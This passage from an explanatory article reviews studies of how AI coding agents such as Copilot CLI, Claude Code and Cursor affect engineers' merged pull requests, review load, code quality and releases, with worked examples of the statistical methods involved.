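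Seniority and length of service mattered much less. Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level ones, and senior engineers had around 22% higher odds. First-year employees were slightly more likely to try it than colleagues with 5 to 15 years at the company.

### Peer influence or similar peers

The association with peers' use doesn't show that engineers copied one another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that influence can't in general be separated from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, when the relevant similarities are unobserved.

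Suppose two engineers who enjoy new tools join the same team because they like the same kind of work. One tries Copilot CLI in January and the other in February, and neither knows what the other is doing. The January engineer's use still predicts the February engineer's, because people with similar tastes tend to work together. Knowing who went first therefore doesn't establish that one influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas show that controls solve this problem only if they capture the traits that drive either the behavior or the ties.

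Microsoft's researchers controlled for career stage, tenure, earlier pull requests and earlier Copilot use. They had no measure of curiosity about tools or of whether a team's codebase suited an agent. Their controls for broad divisions also don't account for events within smaller groups, such as a director telling 80 people to try Copilot CLI.

Engineers' adoption was much more strongly associated with use by their skip-level peers, meaning everyone under the same senior manager, than with use by their code-review partners, whose work they presumably see more of. This gives some reason to suspect shared circumstances, but it is only a hint because the two groups overlap and the model estimates both associations at once. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate influence from similarity, and that a manager's use may come with an explicit or implicit instruction. Their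 advice to make use visible and socially reinforced is sensible, but it depends on engineers actually influencing one another. An employer could test for this influence by randomly choosing teams to receive a demonstration from one of their own members.

### The synthetic control

The researchers' main estimate is that early adopters of either agent merged 24.0% more pull requests than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The estimate depends on a synthetic control, a predicted series of the pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents.

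The method, CausalImpact, comes from Google, where Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, used it to measure the effect of an advertising campaign. At Microsoft it worked as follows:

1. The researchers took engineers who used either agent between January 5 and 11 as the adopters, and sampled others who created pull requests but never used either agent. They kept only people who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, and trimmed the highest and lowest pull-request counts.
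2. They divided the non-adopters at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average merged pull requests per day.
3. The model used the 461 days before the rollout to learn how the ten series, together with a trend, predicted the adopters' daily average.
4. It then used the ten series from the 115 days after the rollout to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents.

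In symbols, the prediction is roughly:

adopters' merged PRs per person on day *t* = trend on day *t* + *β₁* × (group 1 on day *t*) + … + *β₁₀* × (group 10 on day *t*) + error

If the model predicted 0.50 pull requests per person per day and the adopters merged 0.62, the lift would be 0.62 / 0.50 − 1 = 24%. Simple difference-in-differences would use the average change among all non-adopters, whereas this model gives more weight to the groups that tracked the adopters best. Anything that affects both adopters and non-adopters, such as Christmas or a company-wide deadline, should also affect the prediction and so not be counted in the lift.

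The prediction is reliable only if the old relationship between the groups would have continued. Brodersen and colleagues warn that if a campaign's benefits spill over to the comparison markets, the method underestimates its effect. Non-adopters at Microsoft could have benefited from tools that adopters built. But they may also have had to review the adopters' extra pull requests, which would have left less time for their own and made the lift look too large.

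The choice of non-adopters could inflate the lift too. Suppose everyone merges 0.50 pull requests a day until December, when 10% of the eventual comparison group move to work without coding. They merge nothing and have no reason to open a coding agent, so they count as non-adopters and lower the comparison group's average to 0.45. Few adopters are likely to have just stopped coding, because they all used a coding tool in early January. If the model's prediction falls with the comparison group's average, the model will show a lift of 0.50 / 0.45 − 1 = 11% even if the agent has no effect.

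Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test using October 6, 2025, as a false rollout date. The estimated lift was −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%), which is good evidence that the adopters weren't already pulling far ahead in the autumn. The test can't rule out a difference that began in January, whether because non-adopters stopped coding or because adopters were working on a product about to ship.

The lift was 29.4% in February (interval 17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). The researchers conclude that it persisted, whereas an earlier study of open-source projects found that the gain from Cursor faded within months. The agents' users were still ahead in April, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial decline from February. The 24% figure is for people who started in the first week, who may have had more use for an agent than those who started later.

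### Heavy-use weeks

The researchers' other approach compares each engineer's weeks with one another, so it needs no group of non-adopters. It uses a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, which can handle weeks with no merged pull requests. (The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an ordinary regression on the logarithm would have to drop those weeks or alter them.) The model is:

log(expected PRs of engineer *i* in week *t*) = *aᵢ* + *bₜ* + *β₁* × (1 day of use) + *β₂* × (2 days) + *β₃* × (3 days) + *β₄* × (4 days) + *β₅* × (5 or more days)

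Each term in brackets is 1 if the engineer used an agent on that many days in the week and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier regressions, *aᵢ* and *bₜ* are fixed effects for engineers and weeks. A coefficient *β* corresponds to a change of exp(*β*) − 1 relative to that engineer's weeks without an agent.

This is a dose-response design, used to test whether more of a treatment is associated with more of an outcome. Compared with weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more. An engineer who merged 2 in a week without an agent would be expected to merge 2.3 and 3.0 at those levels of use.

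Activity bias alone could produce a curve like this. The term comes from research on advertising, where people who see an ad on a given day are already online and so do more of everything online that day. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a one-day campaign on Yahoo's website. The ad seemed to double searches for the brand among people who saw it, but searches rose almost as much in a randomly chosen control group that saw an unrelated ad. The ad itself increased searches by 5.1%.

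An engineer has to be working to use an agent. Suppose an engineer merges 0.6 pull requests per day of coding, with or without an agent. In weeks without agent use, the engineer codes for an average of 3.5 days because some of those weeks are full of meetings. The average is four days in weeks with three days of agent use, and five days in weeks with five.

| Days of agent use | Days of coding | Merged pull requests | Apparent gain |
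|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 43% |

These invented figures come close to the study's results even though the agent contributes nothing in this example. Weeks of leave could make the problem worse. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't mention removing them, and the term *bₜ* accounts only for holidays that many people take at once. The researchers do note that heavy-use weeks may contain easier tasks, a related concern, so they treat the curve as an association rather than a causal effect.

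*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, at another company, extra days of activity explained only about a fifth of the increase in pull requests associated with AI use. Time at work is therefore less likely to explain all of Microsoft's curve, although some active days can be much busier than others.

The researchers also compared the gains of different groups of engineers at three days of agent use a week. Mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more than in their own weeks without an agent, and junior engineers and senior managers gained more than that. The 21.3% is higher than the 15.0% above because this model assumes that each extra day adds the same amount, when each extra day actually adds more than the last. Junior engineers were less likely to try Copilot CLI but seemed to gain more from using an agent. Employees in their first year had an especially large gain, but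 the researchers caution that some of them were still learning the job.

### Holding coding time constant

A companion study tackles busy weeks directly. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, analyzed 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organization over 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. It covers Copilot inside code editors, not the command-line version. Microsoft's workstations also recorded how long each engineer actively used an editor or a browser. The researchers dropped weeks with less than 10 hours of computer activity and added both measures to the regression:

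log(expected PRs of engineer *i* in week *t*) = *aᵢ* + *bₜ* + *γ₁* × (coding hours) + *γ₂* × (browser hours) + *β* for the level of Copilot use + error

The level of use depends on the week's total of suggestions, prompts and acceptances.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Completed pull requests, compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | – |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
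| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest-use weeks than in weeks without Copilot, at the same number of coding and browser hours. Holding hours constant removes the simplest version of activity bias, in which an engineer just spends more hours coding.

But Copilot can change how many hours an engineer spends coding. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for almost anything the treatment may have affected. If Copilot raises output partly by saving time, coding time is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and holding it constant removes part of the effect. Heilman and colleagues accept this and call their result an efficiency effect, meaning more pull requests per unit of effort. They argue that the total effect on throughput is at least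 as large, provided engineers don't spend the saved time on other kinds of work.

Holding coding hours fixed can show a productivity gain even when throughput hasn't changed. Suppose a manager assigns an engineer four tasks a week, each of which takes five hours without Copilot and four with it. Copilot cuts the coding time from 20 hours to 16, but the engineer completes four pull requests either way, so throughput doesn't change. A regression that holds coding time at 20 hours compares different weeks. A week with Copilot reaches 20 hours only if the manager assigned five tasks, so the regression compares five pull requests with four and estimates a gain of 25%. That is a correct measure of output per coding hour, but in the four-task week Copilot saved the engineer four hours and produced no extra pull requests for the employer.

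Controlling for coding hours also doesn't account for the kind of work done in them. An afternoon of writing new code generates many more autocomplete suggestions than an afternoon of hunting for a bug, and is more likely to end in a pull request. Measured Copilot use may therefore partly reflect how much the engineer typed, so activity bias can remain even with the control.

Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests of alternative explanations, and several of the tests are persuasive. Using Copilot in Word, Teams and other office programs barely predicted pull requests, so the result doesn't seem to reflect general enthusiasm for AI. Teammates' output rose by only 1% to 2% in an engineer's heavy-use weeks, which makes shared deadlines an unlikely cause. Agent use in the previous week had almost no predictive power. Pull requests that touched seven or more files increased the most, by 70% in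 the heaviest-use weeks, so engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

In another test, engineers reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in heavy-use weeks, which is harder to reconcile with Heilman and colleagues' interpretation. They take it as evidence that engineers hadn't simply replaced reviewing with writing, but there is no obvious reason why help with writing code should increase reviews when coding and browser hours are held constant. Engineers would write and review more code in a week when they were energetic or had few interruptions.

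The companion study also weakens the evidence from the dose-response curve for command-line agents. When it measured Copilot use in days per week instead of interactions, the gain in the heaviest weeks rose to 54%. It describes the number of days as largely a proxy for days spent coding. The later study, which has no control for hours, uses the same measure for its 50.1% figure.

The 40.5% and 50.1% gains both compare an engineer's heaviest-use weeks with weeks of no use, so neither is an average gain. Weighting the companion study's three gains by how often each level of use occurred gives an average of about 23%, slightly above the 12.9% to 21.8% from Cui and colleagues' randomized experiment at Microsoft. The comparison is loose because the tools and populations differed, but it suggests that the companion study's average isn't far too high.

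### Copilot CLI compared with Claude Code

Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, Copilot CLI was associated with about twice the gain of Claude Code. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't (23.0% to 26.8%), compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code users (9.4% to 13.6%). The intervals are narrow, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but they don't account for differences between the two groups of users and their work.

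Microsoft gave Claude Code to particular divisions and people, so its users worked on different products from most Copilot CLI users. Each engineer's intercept accounts for how many pull requests they usually merge, but not for how well their work suits an agent or how much busier they are in weeks when they use one. The comparison also leaves out everyone who used both agents, whose data could have shown how the same person did with each.

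The model also treats one day of use in a week the same as five. Suppose each agent raised weekly output by 5% for each day of use, and Copilot CLI users averaged four days in the weeks they used it while Claude Code users averaged two. The model would estimate a 20% gain for Copilot CLI and a 10% gain for Claude Code, even though the two agents were equally effective per day.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result surprising because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. They suggest that engineers used the agents for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better because Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes it. Rajesh Jha, who led Experiences and Devices, also valued being able to shape Copilot CLI for Microsoft's own code and workflows, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot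 CLI*. If this better fit explains the gap, the result is of little use to other companies choosing between the two agents.

Jha was explaining why the division would stop using Claude Code by the end of June. The researchers ended their data on April 29, shortly before Microsoft announced the change, so that they wouldn't count engineers forced to switch as voluntary adopters of Copilot CLI. Windows Central reports that staff tended to prefer Claude Code, and that saving money before the new financial year was probably one motive for the change. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* summarizes a report that by October Microsoft had cut its planned spending of $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology by a third.

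The finding favored Microsoft's own product just as the company was moving its staff to it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages their use and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They report no explicit pressure but say their position may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. They also say they used GitHub Copilot, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus models, to write the paper's first draft and the code behind every quantitative result, which they then verified.

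## A software company's target of doubling merged pull requests

Microsoft's researchers used merged pull requests to measure what engineers produced. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company sent several hundred engineers an email, which the company later published, asking them to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The officer would measure their progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

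*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford led by Hao He, describes what followed without naming the company. The researchers combined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, with usage logs from Cursor and Claude Code and most employees' job titles. The company took no part in the analysis. It was young, keen on AI, and didn't cap spending on tokens, so the researchers consider its results close to the best a firm could expect.

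The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By the company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced nothing that month, output rose by a factor of 2.31, so the company had passed its target about two months early. Output also rose by a factor of 2.3 among the 246 developers who were active throughout, so hiring faster programmers doesn't explain the increase.

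### Why early adopters can spoil the comparison

Some developers at the company used Cursor well before the target, and many more started with Claude Code in the wave that followed it. According to the logs, 451 of the 564 developers with at least three active months adopted one of the two tools, and 113 never did. Because adoption dates varied, a staggered difference-in-differences design can compare the change in each adopter's output around their own adoption date with the change among other developers over the same months. The target applied to everyone from the same day, so its direct effect is much harder to separate from other changes that summer.

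An ordinary regression with fixed effects can go wrong here, because it also uses people who have already adopted as a comparison group for those who adopt later. In this invented example, AI helps both developers, and it helps the early adopter more as time passes:

| Pull requests | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter, uses AI from April | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| Late adopter, uses AI from May | 20 | 20 | 24 |

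Between March and April, the early adopter gains 4 pull requests and the late adopter gains none, so the estimated effect is +4, which is correct. Between April and May, the late adopter gains 4 and the early adopter gains 12, so the estimated effect is 4 − 12 = −8. The regression averages the two to −2, which implies that AI reduces each developer's pull requests by 2 a month, although the true effects are +4, +16 and +4. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the method, calls subtractions like the second one "forbidden comparisons".

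Econometricians have since developed estimators that avoid them. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) describes one, the imputation estimator of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. The analyst estimates each person's usual output and each month's general level using only observations without AI, then uses these estimates to predict what the adopters would have produced without it. Subtracting that prediction from their actual output gives the estimated effect. In the example, this is +4 for April, but there is no estimate for May because everyone has AI by then.

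The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator instead combines many small comparisons, an approach that *{did2s}* (2021), a guide to software for these methods, calls aggregation. Each comparison measures how a group of developers who adopted in the same month changed between the month before adoption and a later month. He's team compared that change with the change over the same period among developers who had not yet adopted.

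### One dataset, several answers

The researchers' regressions use the logarithm of monthly pull requests, so a coefficient of 0.354 means 42% more pull requests (exp(0.354) ≈ 1.42).

| Calculation | Coefficient | Change in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average, April 2026 against early 2025 | – | +109% (2.09×) |
| Adoption, allowing for one company-wide step after June 2025 | 0.354 | +42% |
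| Adoption, with fixed effects for every month | 0.201 | +22% |
| Adoption, Callaway–Sant'Anna | 0.162 | +18%, not significant |
| Adoption, imputation | 0.132 | +14%, significant only at the 10% level |
| Adoption and accumulated use, at the level of April 2026 | 0.38 | +46% (1.46×) |

The researchers prefer the last figure, 1.46×. It comes from a model that lets the gain grow with experience:

log(PRs of developer *i* in month *t*) = *aᵢ* + *bₜ* + *β₁* × (uses AI in month *t*) + *β₂* × log(1 + AI-written lines up to month *t* − 1) + error

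Much of the fall from 2.09 to 1.46 comes from the term *bₜ*, which removes the growth shared by developers with and without recorded AI use. Some of that shared growth may still be due to AI, because 36 of the 113 apparent non-adopters had at least one pull request that the company had labeled "created-by-ai". When the researchers treated these labels as evidence of adoption, the 42% in the table rose to 51%.

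Within the 1.46×, the jump on adoption is 0.11 log points, a rise of about 12%, and accumulated use supplies the other 0.27. The researchers interpret this as a gain that grows with use, which the arithmetic only partly supports. Their estimate of *β₂* is 0.025, so each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written lines is associated with only 1.7% more pull requests. Reaching 0.27 takes about 50,000 accumulated lines. Because the scale is logarithmic, the first 1,000 lines contribute 0.17 and the other 49,000 only 0.10. An agent can write 1,000 lines in a few days, so much of the estimated effect of accumulated use could be a second jump soon after adoption.

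Tracking output month by month around adoption shows larger gains of 1.51× after three months, 1.55× after six and 1.99× after nine. But this calculation accounts for only one company-wide change, a step in June 2025. For a developer who started that July, the ninth month was April 2026, when output was rising across the company.

He's team argues that Callaway–Sant'Anna understates the effect because it counts the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a calendar effect rather than an effect of AI. This would be right if AI caused the surge even among people without recorded use. But the approaching deadline could also have caused it, and a comparison group is meant to remove company-wide changes. The team adds that a single average describes a growing effect poorly. That is a fair reason not to compare the average with the 1.46×, which describes one late month. It doesn't explain why the newer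 methods also give estimates below the ordinary regression's 22%, since growing effects normally make that regression's estimate too low, as in the example.

All these estimates are probably less reliable for the final months because there were so few non-users. In March and April 2026, only 36 developers had at least one month without recorded AI use. Based on the records, adoption probably produced some gain, averaging 14% to 22% on most of the stricter estimates. The 46% estimate depends on the further assumption that accumulated use caused the output associated with it.

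### Who gained

After adoption, output rose much more among the quarter of adopters who used AI most than among average and light users. None of the groups had been pulling ahead before adoption, which rules out the simplest kind of selection, that adopters whose output was already rising faster became the heaviest users.

This still doesn't prove that heavier use caused the larger gain, because the researchers grouped people by what they did after adopting. Two equally good programmers with identical past records might start using Claude Code on the same day, after which one gets a new product to build and the other gets three months of planning. The first will use more AI and open more pull requests, and so will be in the heavy-use group, even if AI adds the same 10% to the output of both. A developer who ships more code for any reason also accumulates more AI-written lines. For these reasons,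 the researchers present the pattern as descriptive.

Pull requests rose by 27% among individual contributors, the lowest of the four engineering grades, and by 38% to 42% in the three grades above, but these differences were not statistically significant. Managers' pull requests rose by 86%, from a low base. He's team suggests that AI made it easier for managers to return to code they no longer knew well.

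The age of the code mattered more. Adoption was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was only 12%, which was not distinguishable from zero. That fits METR's first trial, in which experienced developers on large, mature projects were slower with AI. A company with twenty years of code should probably not expect this company's results.

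The researchers also tested whether better models caused the gain. They compared AI users with non-users in the same month after each of three Claude releases. Relative to non-users, users gained somewhat after Sonnet 4.5, stayed level after Opus 4.5 and fell somewhat after Opus 4.6, but none of these changes was significant at the 5% level. A made-up release date in August 2025 gave an estimate more than half the size of the one for Sonnet 4.5. So few non-users were left by the last release that the test could easily have missed a real improvement, and it can't detect one that reached users and non-users alike.

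### Four tests for gaming

Counting pull requests is less crude than counting tokens, which employees at other companies have used needlessly to climb leaderboards. Developers can still inflate the count by splitting changes or submitting trivial ones. The researchers looked for signs of this in the timing, size and type of pull requests and in the hours people worked.

Output rose when each developer started using AI. If the target itself had led people to inflate their counts, output should have jumped when the company announced it. With adoption held constant, pull requests were only about 10% higher after June 2025, and the difference almost disappeared when the researchers used the labels to identify more adopters. But the target also prompted much of the adoption, and a developer who took up Claude Code to produce more and smaller pull requests would show the same rise at adoption.

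Splitting work into more pull requests should make each one smaller, but they grew. The typical pull request went from about 118 changed lines to 195, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Total lines changed per developer also rose, from 5,246 a month to 12,505, but that increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added fixed effects for every month. This is good evidence that developers weren't just dividing the same code among more pull requests. It is weaker evidence against splitting in general, because AI tends to write more code for the same job, as METR's first trial found. If a change that once took 120 lines now takes 400, a developer can split it into two pull requests of 200 lines, each still larger than the original.

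The researchers used titles and branch names to classify pull requests by type of work. They estimate that, at the level of use in April 2026, AI users opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features, 2.6 times as many for bug fixes and 1.9 times as many for maintenance. The extra output was therefore not mostly routine chores such as updating software packages, though titles don't show whether anyone wanted the new features. AI also writes tidier titles than people do, so the researchers could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests but only 63% of the others, which exaggerates the growth of the named categories.

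The last test is whether people simply worked more. Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside a developer's normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The time between the first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, so longer hours can explain only a small part of the increase. If anything, the timestamps overstate the extra hours, since each additional pull request adds another timestamp. The timestamps don't show what developers gave up to fit more pull requests into a day, such as careful reading of their colleagues' code.

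Together, the tests make it unlikely that the doubling was mostly fake, but they can't distinguish useful pull requests from ones that developers wouldn't have bothered to make before the target. He et al. had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records. They suggest comparing the company with similar firms that adopted AI without making pull requests an official goal.

### What the extra pull requests cost

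Monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The researchers call this increase a lower bound on the growth in use because it leaves out Cursor. Leaving out Cursor understates total spending in July, but it may overstate the growth since then, because the company retired Cursor in February 2026 and some of the spending on Claude Code replaced it.

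The cost of each extra pull request depends on the estimate of how much AI increased output. If AI caused the entire rise from 21.2 to 44.3, then $856 bought 23 more pull requests, at $37 each. If the gain was 1.46×, developers would have opened about 30 without AI, and each of the other 14 cost $61. If the imputation estimate of 14% also held in April, AI added between five and six pull requests, at more than $150 each. These figures exclude the time colleagues spent reading the code.

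Reviewers' time was the scarcer resource. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly through hiring, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by automating more of the reviews.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
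| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing fast. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

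Pull requests that carried the AI label took 22% longer from first commit to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. Most of the delay came after a human reviewer had first looked at them. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times also rose across 718 firms after agents arrived. At He's company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through human review, which was still slower than before the rush. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours, up from 63.

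Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce the load on human reviewers. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. The comparison doesn't establish causation, since people with the longest queues have the most reason to try an AI reviewer.

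### Whether a flat revert rate still means good code

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed about the same as review moved to machines, and the share it later reverted was flat or slightly lower. The researchers take this as evidence against an acute collapse in quality, but not as proof that quality didn't suffer.

Even that modest reading depends on what a merge and a revert now involve. When a colleague had to approve each change, a steady merge rate meant that colleagues were as satisfied with the changes as before. Late in the period, the company began to let AI approve some pull requests automatically, and for those the merge rate shows only that one automated system accepted another's work. The arrangement isn't unusual. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organizations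 relied on agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

Reverts also depend on people, because somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults early. Developers also have less reason to revert a change when an agent can write a patch in minutes. The company's records are compatible with such a shift, since the estimated growth in reverts was 1.4 times, compared with 2.6 times for bug fixes.

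Extra bug fixes could also mean that developers were clearing a backlog of old faults, so the researchers tested whether AI-written code needed more repair. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which faulty code wouldn't explain, so these developers were apparently busier overall. The test is reassuring but coarse, because it doesn't show whether the fix was to the same code, and it misses repairs by anyone other than the original author. Counts of outages or customer-reported faults would depend less on who reviews the code, but the researchers didn't have them.

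### A gain that faded in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable result in an earlier study of Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They identified 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had similar histories but no such file, and compared the two groups using the imputation estimator.

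In the first month after adoption, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 28.6% on average, and the number of commits didn't change significantly. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, rose by 30.3%, and its score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 41.6%. Both of these increases lasted.

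Complexity grows with the size of a codebase. In a separate model that accounts for size and pace of work, Cursor projects were only about 9% more complex than comparable ones. He and Miller's team also found that rising complexity slowed later work, but not by enough to explain why the gain vanished. They estimate that complexity would have had to rise by around 300% to cancel out the gain. They think it more likely that many developers lost interest in Cursor and stopped using it. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when someone was still editing the Cursor file.

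That is probably one reason the company's gain lasted. A configuration file shows that somebody once tried Cursor, whereas the company's logs record use every month. The company's developers were also paid employees with a target to meet, and they had later and better models.

The company's result looks more unusual beside a follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), which examined open-source projects that began to accept pull requests from agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Commits rose by 36% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, but by a statistically insignificant 3% where developers already had an AI code editor. The company had Cursor before Claude Code and would belong in the second group, yet its output kept rising. However, the finding for that group is based on only 117 projects and 73 comparison projects, and some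 of them were already becoming more complex before the agent was introduced.

Complexity rose by 35% in the first group of projects and 43% in the second, so it increased whether or not the work sped up. He's team did not measure complexity at the company. The company's developers may have avoided the problem through better testing and review, or they may have been building up code that will slow them down after the records end in April 2026.

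## Code written and software released by 100,000 GitHub developers

He's team had no release records, so they couldn't tell how much of the company's extra code reached customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured releases as well as commits. They joined public GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers to Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. They estimate that three successive generations of AI tools raised developers' commits by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

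### Three generations of tools

The study sorts tools by how much they do without a person:

- *Autocomplete* suggests code while the developer types. The researchers studied people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered no other AI feature.
- *Synchronous agents* edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Microsoft's records gave the date of first use for Copilot. For Claude Code, the researchers took the date on which a developer first committed a CLAUDE.md file to a public project.
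- *Asynchronous agents* take a task, work on it alone on a remote machine and return a pull request. Copilot's cloud agent and OpenAI's Codex both leave marks on their pull requests, which gave the dates.

People who adopt an asynchronous agent also use synchronous ones about five times as much as before, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The researchers credited commits inside an agent's own pull requests to the asynchronous agent, and credited any rise in these developers' other commits to synchronous agents. This assumes that an asynchronous agent doesn't change what its user does the rest of the time. For example, if Codex fixes bugs overnight and the developer uses the time saved to write a new feature, the researchers would credit the feature to synchronous agents.

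### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

An event study lines people up by the date something happened to them and tracks their output before and after it. A matched event study also pairs each person with a comparison partner. For someone who adopted Claude Code on September 10, 2025, the researchers looked for developers who opened a pull request on September 10, 2024, and never visibly adopted any of the tools. They chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's, and compared the adopter's output in autumn 2025 with the partner's in autumn 2024.

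A comparison group from 2025 would include some developers who used agents without leaving a trace, and the actual non-users might be less active developers. Going back a year avoids both problems, and taking the same week of the year lines up holidays and academic terms.

However, comparing adopters with their partners can't account for other changes between the two years. If developers became 15% busier in late 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, the study would count that increase as an effect of AI. Adopters and partners moved together in the 11 weeks before adoption, but that is a short period for detecting such a change. Developers in 2024 could also use autocomplete and chatbots, so the estimates for agents measure a gain over those tools, not over working without AI.

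The researchers divide each person's weekly output by that person's own average over the 11 weeks before adoption, and estimate:

(adopter's relative output in week *k*) − (partner's relative output in week *k*) = *αᵢ* + *βₖ* + error

Here *k* counts weeks from adoption and *αᵢ* is a fixed effect for the pair. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 and the partner from 5 to 5.5, their relative outputs are 2.25 and 1.10, and the effect is the difference, 1.15, or 115%. The main results are averages over weeks 21 to 30, because many people experiment heavily with a new tool at first.

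### Checks against activity bias

The matching requires both people to be active around the adoption date, which removes some activity bias. But someone who sets up a new tool may be expecting a busier few months than someone who opens a pull request. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Like Claude Code, Docker leaves a configuration file that shows when a developer adopted it.

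Commits jumped after developers adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then fell back within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro adopters, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 23% higher for Docker adopters. They were 109% higher for adopters of synchronous agents. Even if the whole Docker effect were activity bias, subtracting it would leave an increase of 86%.

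The effect of synchronous agents also lasted. It was 115% in the first ten weeks, 90% in the next ten and 109% in the ten after that. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise to better models, but Hua and He's team, who compared developers in the same months, found no significant gain from new models. Demirer and colleagues' comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of a better model from a general increase in activity that winter, so the disagreement remains open.

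Randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues, a group that included Demirer and Musolff, found that autocomplete increased completed tasks by 26%. The event study finds 36% more commits, which Demirer and colleagues consider consistent with the experiments. The agreement is loose, because a commit isn't a completed task and the event study's estimate for pull requests is only 11%. The experiments didn't cover agents, so they can't confirm the event study's much larger figures for them.

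### From lines of code to releases

For both autocomplete and synchronous agents, the gain shrinks from lines of code to releases.

| Increase 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
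| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Asynchronous agents increase the number of pull requests more than the number of commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves. The study gives no separate figure for their effect on releases, because a release belongs to a whole project and the researchers couldn't isolate the agent's contribution.

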